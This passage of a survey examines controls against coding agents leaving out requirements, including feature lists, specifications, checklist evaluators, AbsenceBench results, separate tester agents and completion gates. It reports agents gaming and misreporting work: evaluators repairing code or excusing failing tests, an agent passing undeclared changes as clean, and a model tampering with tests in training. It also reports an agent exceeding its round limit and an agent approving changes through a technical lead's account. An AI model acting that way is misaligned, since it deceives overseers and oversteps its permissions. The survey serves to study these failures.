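Anthropic stored the list as JSON because it was more robust than ordinary text notes, according to ZenML's *Long-Running Agent Harness for Multi-Context Software Development* (2025).

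If an agent stops before building the manager's approval into the refund service, the list still shows the approval as failing. But the initializer can list only the features it identifies, and it could not have inferred the shop's limit of 500 dollars. The agent that builds a feature also decides whether it passes, so it might mark the confirmation email as passing after seeing "Email sent" on the screen, without checking the customer's inbox.

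Nobody appears to have published a controlled comparison of the same agent with and without the list. Testing the agent with and without the whole harness would not isolate the list's effect, because the harness also limits each session to one feature, adds progress notes and provides a browser for testing.

The need for such a control can also change with the model. Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to wrap up its work early as it neared its perceived context limit, so Anthropic made the harness restart it with a clean context. Claude Opus 4.5 mostly did not wrap up early, and Anthropic dropped the restarts. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* gives this as an example of an assumption that became outdated.

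### Specifications written before the code

In spec-driven development, a developer and an agent write down what the software must do before the agent writes any code. *Spec-Driven Development* (2026) describes two popular tools. GitHub's Spec Kit has separate commands to turn a prompt into a detailed specification, produce a technical plan, and break the plan into tasks, which the agent then implements one at a time. Amazon's Kiro leads the user through similar documents for requirements, design and tasks. A person is supposed to review each document before the agent moves on.

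For the manager's approval, the three documents might contain the following:

| Document | Content |
|---|---|
| Requirements | R4: A refund above 500 dollars stays pending until a manager approves it |
| Design | Each refund has a status, and the payment module pays only approved refunds (R4) |
| Tasks | T7: Add the status (R4). T8: Block payment of pending refunds (R4). T9: Build the managers' approval page (R4). T10: Try a 501-dollar refund (R4) |

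Anyone can search the task list for a requirement's label, such as R4, and easily spot a requirement that has no task. However, each new document can also omit a requirement. In Zeng and colleagues' benchmark, the workflow that began with a designer's plan met the fewest requirements.

The broadest independent study is *Spec-Driven Development as Prescribed and as Practiced* (Agarwal, Singhal and colleagues, 2026). It draws on Reddit discussions, 266 active repositories and interviews with 21 practitioners, eight of whom had made such tools. Practitioners reported that agents behaved more reliably with specifications but that planning and review took more effort. They used specifications mainly for new features. The evidence on reliability is self-reported, because the repositories do not show how an agent would have behaved without a specification. Agarwal and colleagues point out that most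 earlier evaluations cover only the evaluators' own projects.

Interviewees mainly described checking the code against the specification when they completed a change, not afterwards. A team that works this way might not notice if an agent deleted an approval step three months later. *The Spec Growth Engine* (2026) classifies Kiro as a tool whose users delete the specification once a feature ships, which would make later checks impossible. But Agarwal and colleagues found 98,574 Kiro documents in public repositories, so many users evidently keep their specifications.

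*Spec Kit Agents* (Taghavi and Bhavani, 2026) compared runs with and without automatic steps that look up relevant code before each phase of a Spec Kit workflow and check the documents it produces. Across 128 runs on 32 features from five repositories, these steps raised the quality score given by a language model by 0.15 points on a scale from 1 to 5. All of the runs followed a specification, so the result does not show whether having a specification helps. The score also combines omissions with other quality problems.

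Abdo and Brom (2026), in *A Gated Spec-Driven Workflow*, analysed the logs of nine features that they had built with Claude Code, including a Fortran solver, several books and the paper itself. The user approved each document before the next stage, and a separate reviewer agent checked it against a fixed list of defects. In the four projects with reviewer reports, the first review found a defect serious enough to block progress in 15 of 20 documents, although the reviewer decided what counted as blocking. Five of the nine features finished with every planned task done, but without a comparison group, it is unknown how many would have done so without the workflow.

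After each block of tasks, the main agent in this workflow also compared the files with an earlier inventory. In 11 of 247 checks, it recorded changes that no task had declared. This check catches unrequested changes but would miss an agent that skipped the manager's approval, because that agent would not have changed any unexpected file.

In Li and colleagues' SWE-Clar experiment, agents did far better with the complete requirements than with an incomplete request. This is the strongest evidence that written requirements reduce omissions, but the researchers supplied those requirements. A specification that an agent drafts from a one-line request contains only what the agent can infer, unless a person corrects it. According to *The Spec Growth Engine*, the software consultant Birgitta Böckeler observed that agents produce varying results even from a precise specification.

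### Scoring an agent's work against a checklist

Evaluators can turn a specification into a checklist and have a model go through it. *The Verification Horizon*, the Qwen Team's June 2026 paper, tests an evaluator agent that does this for whole programs. It splits the specification into N checkable items, inspects the program and calculates a pass rate:

pass rate = number of items that pass / N

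A perfect evaluator would give the refund service 3/8. The agent also gives an overall score, because some items matter more than others.

The Qwen Team compared the evaluator's scores with the results of the original projects' tests on 104 tasks, with up to four versions of each program by different models. The team then revised the evaluator's instructions several times to correct recurring mistakes. The table shows how often the evaluator picked the version with the best test results, and how closely its two scores correlated with those results (1 is perfect agreement).

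| Instructions added | Picked the best version | Correlation, pass rate | Correlation, overall score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run tests instead of only reading the code | 57.9% | 0.50 | 0.49 |
| Also try the program from start to finish | 63.9% | 0.62 | 0.53 |
| Do not repair the code, rely on its own tests or excuse failures | 62.4% | 0.60 | 0.56 |
| Read only the code that matters | 67.4% | 0.56 | 0.60 |
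| A long list of further rules and prohibitions | 59.6% | 0.52 | 0.54 |

The evaluator behaviour behind the third row is the most worrying for anyone looking for omissions. The evaluator sometimes fixed the program before scoring it, which would hide a missing feature. It also occasionally dismissed a failing test as unimportant on the grounds that the program's behaviour was acceptable.

The last row suggests that an evaluator can have too many instructions. The difference may be partly due to chance, since a closely related model's results varied by about ten percentage points between repeated runs. The Qwen Team says the overall score tracks the tests much better than the pass rate does, but its own figures show the reverse for the first three sets of instructions. The plain checklist therefore did not do as badly as the paper suggests.

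A stronger model, Claude Opus 4.7, picked the best version 70.4% of the time, but the programs it passed, with a score of at least 8, had an average test score of only 0.615 out of 1. Even the 30 programs it scored 10 or higher averaged 0.721. A team that relied on this evaluator alone to decide when an agent had finished would accept a lot of unfinished or faulty work.

Checklists can also select examples for training. The Qwen Team trained one copy of a model on about 9,100 programs that the evaluator had passed and another on the same number chosen at random. On a benchmark for building whole programs, the first scored 23.5 and the second 21.6. A third copy, trained on all 19,050 available programs, scored 24.8. These scores don't separate omissions from errors.

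The team's checklists for web pages averaged 26 items per task. Models judging with them ranked eight web-building models much as people did, but agreed with people on only 34% to 41% of individual comparisons. When the judges looked only at code and screenshots, the models in training learned to write longer code to raise their scores. A judge that clicked through the page did not reward this, because extra code does not make a broken button work.

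**The omission rubric.** The same paper contains a rubric for scoring agents' behaviour from 4 (no apparent problem) to 0. It covers six kinds of bad behaviour, one of which is omission. Its items for omission include these:

| Item | Score of 4 | Score of 2 | Score of 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deliverables | All files, links, commands and instructions are there | The user has to ask for more | Nothing usable |
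| Edge cases | Sufficient coverage | Average coverage | The gaps make the software unusable |
| Verification | Checks the critical paths | Checks only the ordinary case | Checks nothing but claims to have done so |
| Completion of each stage | Plan, code, tests and summary are complete | Some stages are incomplete | No finished deliverable |
| Tools | Uses the tools the task needs | Uses too few of them | The task fails because of an unused tool |

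This is broader than an omission error in software because a missing link in the final message also lowers the score. It is also narrower in one way, because when several problems occur together, the rubric gives "misunderstanding", which includes broken business rules, precedence over omission. The missing approval could therefore be classified as a misunderstanding.

The Qwen Team used the rubric to compare ordinary training on developers' conversations with training that also pushed the model away from responses developers had objected to. Among solved tasks, every category improved, by 0.5% to 6.8%. Among unsolved tasks, the team highlighted large gains in efficiency and communication and a smaller one in reliability, but did not highlight any in omissions. The training data may explain this, since 57% of developers' negative reactions concerned faulty execution and 21% concerned misunderstandings,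 leaving less than a quarter for omissions and all other complaints.

According to Abdo and Brom, the ANCHOR benchmark scores agents on checklists of constraints, such as which files to change and what to report. The best system met 70.1% of the individual constraints, but it met all of a task's constraints in only 19.0% of tasks.

If a project has no written requirements, someone has to write the checklist first. The O'Reilly article reports that a model did this badly when it had to find behaviours and write requirements at the same time. The developer who wrote the article now has the model list the behaviours it finds in each file, derive requirements from that list and the documentation, check that every behaviour has a requirement, and return to any file with gaps. The written list preserves behaviours that the model would otherwise lose. He reports finding bugs in almost every project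 he has tried the method on, but he reports no trial comparing it with a simpler review. He has applied for a patent on parts of the method.

### Whether AI reviewers notice what is missing

Many teams have an AI model review an agent's code, often without a checklist. This requires the basic skill of noticing what is missing, which Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues (2025) tested in *AbsenceBench*. They removed about a tenth of the lines from a document, gave a model both the original and the shortened version, and asked it to list the missing lines. The documents were poems, number sequences and the changed lines of GitHub pull requests.

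The F1 score combines precision and recall. A score of 100 means that the model listed every missing line and nothing else.

| Model | Poems | Numbers | Pull requests | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, with extended reasoning | 87.3 | 95.4 | 30.9 | 71.2 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with extended reasoning | 72.7 | 96.0 | 40.0 | 69.6 |
| GPT-4.1 | 54.3 | 57.5 | 36.2 | 49.3 |
| GPT-4o | 38.4 | 48.1 | 39.4 | 42.0 |
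| Llama 4 Maverick | 32.8 | 58.7 | 29.0 | 40.2 |

None of the 14 models scored above 40 on pull requests, and the models that did well on numbers were hardly better there than the others.

Models found added text much more easily than deleted text. When Fu and colleagues inserted lines from *Harry Potter* instead of deleting lines, the three models they tested scored about 99.5 on poems and at least 86 on pull requests. Models also did worse when fewer lines were missing, which is a problem for reviewing code that is nearly complete.

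Fu and colleagues suspect that the cause is attention, the mechanism by which a model relates pieces of text to each other, because a deleted line leaves nothing for the model to attend to. Consistent with this, scores rose by 35.7% on average when the researchers put a visible marker in place of each missing line. Feature lists and traceability matrices may help for the same reason, because a model can read an empty cell or the word "failing" next to a requirement.

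Newer scores are scarce. In June 2026, the AbsenceBench website, *Language Models Can't Tell What's Missing*, still showed the 2025 results at the top. Wizwand's *Omission Detection on AbsenceBench (val)*, which collects benchmark results, has a May 2026 entry in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet averages 81.1, with 98.6 on poems, 100 on numbers and only 44.7 on pull requests. The label "PDF→code" suggests that the model wrote a program to make the comparison. The entry needs confirmation, and the model is too old for its scores to show much about current models.

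A coding agent can also do this task easily by running a standard file-comparison program, which lists deleted lines exactly. Such a program can't check the code of a payment module against a requirement like "a manager must approve refunds above 500 dollars". A reviewer of new software has to work out what the missing code would do, which AbsenceBench doesn't test.

An unreviewed blog experiment, Vagabond Research's *The Bug That Shipped*, comes closer to ordinary code review. In more than 3,000 trials, five models wrote code for ten common tasks and then reviewed it in the same session. Each task had a well-known way to fail in production. The models mentioned this failure in about 13% of open reviews, and in every trial where the experimenter asked a pointed question about it.

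One task was a program that runs scheduled jobs. If a company runs two copies, each copy sends every email and takes every payment, because nothing coordinates them. Four of the five models never mentioned this in an open review, and the fifth mentioned it in 8% of its trials. When the experimenter asked what would happen with two copies, all five explained the problem.

Code that lacks this coordination omits an implicit requirement, at least for a company that runs several copies. The models could evidently recognise the omission. But the question named the condition that causes the failure, so the 100% shows that models can answer a pointed question, not that they can come up with it themselves. Whoever writes the checklist still has to think of the case of two copies. The results also varied by task, and one model caught a problem with concurrent use in 99% of its open reviews.

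A reviewer working in a new session might be less inclined to approve its own work. Abdo and Brom cite a study in which reviewers in a new session found more planted errors than reviewers making a second pass in the original session. But the difference between a review in a new session and a single review in the original session was not statistically significant.

### Separate testers

A separate agent can test the finished software by using it instead of reading the code. In a follow-up from March 2026, Anthropic describes a harness with three agents. A planner expands a prompt of one to four sentences into a specification, a builder writes the application, and an evaluator clicks through it in a browser. Before the builder starts each part, it agrees with the evaluator on the criteria for counting that part as done. The level editor of a video game maker had 27 criteria.

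Anthropic gave the same one-sentence request for the game maker to this harness and to a single agent, both using Claude Opus 4.5. In the single agent's game, the characters appeared on the screen but did not respond to the controls. The harness's game was playable, although one level had a wall too high to jump over. The harness cost more than 20 times as much as the single agent.

This comparison used one run of each builder, and an Anthropic engineer judged the results. The planner had also expanded the request to 16 features, so the two builders worked from different requirements. A single agent with 20 times its usual budget might have repaired the controls too.

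The evaluator's reports are better evidence about omissions. In a later run with Claude Opus 4.6, the harness built a music production program in about four hours for $124. The specification required that users be able to move clips along the timeline and that instruments have control panels, and the evaluator reported that both features were missing. In the second round, it found that the record button was a stub that changed its appearance but captured no sound, which someone who only looked at the screen could easily have missed.

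Anthropic had to revise the evaluator's instructions repeatedly to improve its judgement. Early versions found real problems but then rationalised approving the work, much as the Qwen Team's evaluator rationalised failing tests. Later versions still missed bugs in features they had not tested thoroughly. In Smyth and colleagues' experiment, adding subagents similarly helped find more planted defects but did not make incomplete reviews more candid.

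With Opus 4.6, Anthropic had the evaluator check the program at the end instead of after every part. The company concluded that an evaluator is worth its cost only on tasks that the model cannot do reliably alone. That is reasonable, but a shop owner ordering a refund service can't easily tell whether the model could build it reliably without an evaluator.

### Gates that an agent cannot open itself

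A completion gate prevents a run from ending until some condition holds. For the refund service, a program could list the eight requirements and keep the run going while any of them lacks evidence. The evidence for the manager's approval might be a record of a 900-dollar refund that stayed pending until a manager logged in and released it. A sample feature list from JR Academy, a training provider, has an "evidence" field of this kind, but the list is an illustration with no published results.

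Such a gate may fail if the agent operates it. In Abdo and Brom's workflow, the main agent ran the file checks, judged the results and was supposed to stop whenever it found an undeclared change. It stopped in only four of the 11 cases it recorded. It passed other undeclared changes as clean or included them in a new inventory.

Abdo and Brom cite two further examples. In a workflow for scientific software, a loop ran for 67 rounds although its instructions, the only place a limit was set, capped it at 30. At a financial technology start-up that required a second person to approve changes, 71 of 263 changes had no approval other than one that an agent had submitted through the technical lead's account.

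Software outside the agent's control can enforce the rule instead. In the scientific workflow, a two-agent loop with limits written into the program completed about as many files as a larger group of agents, at about a third of the cost per file. Enforcing a limit therefore need not be expensive, though the comparison did not measure missing requirements.

An agent can also weaken the gate if it can edit the tests. The Qwen Team found that a model in training tampered with the tests in 3.7% of its runs and with the software that runs them in 8.3%. Those runs passed less often than average (47% and 41% respectively, against 60%). The model retrieved an existing solution in 4.3% of its runs, and 72% of those passed.

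The team then compared training with and without a monitor that penalised such shortcuts. Across three benchmarks, the share of tasks the model passed by using a shortcut fell from 28.6% to 0.6%, and the share it passed without one rose from 40.2% to 60.5%. This is one of the few trials with a proper comparison. However, it measures cheating, and an agent can leave out the manager's approval without cheating.

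Tests that the builder cannot edit cover only what their author thought to test. In Ma and colleagues' experiment, some agents passed nearly every test but delivered libraries with missing parts. Checking evidence for each requirement would also miss such gaps if, for example, the record of a refund came from a demonstration page instead of the service itself.

No published trial appears to compare an agent that decides for itself when to stop with one that must supply evidence for every requirement. Researchers could run one on existing tasks by giving both agents the same requirements and budget, keeping some tests hidden from them, and counting what each agent left out. The equal budget matters because an agent that has to return to its work will usually do better than one that stops after its first attempt.

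### What each control can find

The ratings below refer to evidence that a control reduces omissions by coding agents, not to its usefulness in general.

| Control | An omission it can find | An omission it can miss | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature list that starts as "failing" | A listed feature that nobody built | A feature missing from the list, or a stub that the builder passes | Weak: descriptions without a controlled comparison |
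| Specification written by an agent | A requirement with no task | A rule the user never mentioned | Weak: interviews and case studies |
| Complete requirements from the user | A stated behaviour that the agent would otherwise not know about | A requirement the user forgot | Moderate: one controlled experiment with two cheap models |
| Evaluator with a requirement checklist | A listed behaviour that fails when the evaluator tries it | A behaviour the evaluator excuses or only reads about | Weak: studies of agreement with tests, without a count of omissions |
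| Open review by a model | A missing check close to existing code | Coordination between two copies of a program | Weak: an unreviewed experiment in which most reviews missed the problem |
| Pointed question to a model | The failure that the question describes | Any failure that nobody asks about | Weak: the same unreviewed experiment |
| Separate agent that uses the software | A record button that records nothing | A rare case that the agent does not try | Weak: a few demonstrations and one uncontrolled comparison |
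| Tests the builder can run but not edit | Behaviour that the tests check | A library part that the tests never use | Moderate: one small controlled experiment |
| Evidence for each requirement | A requirement with no evidence | A requirement with misleading evidence | None: no published trial |
| Traceability links | A requirement with no code | A stub with a link to its requirement | None for agents: experiments with people only |
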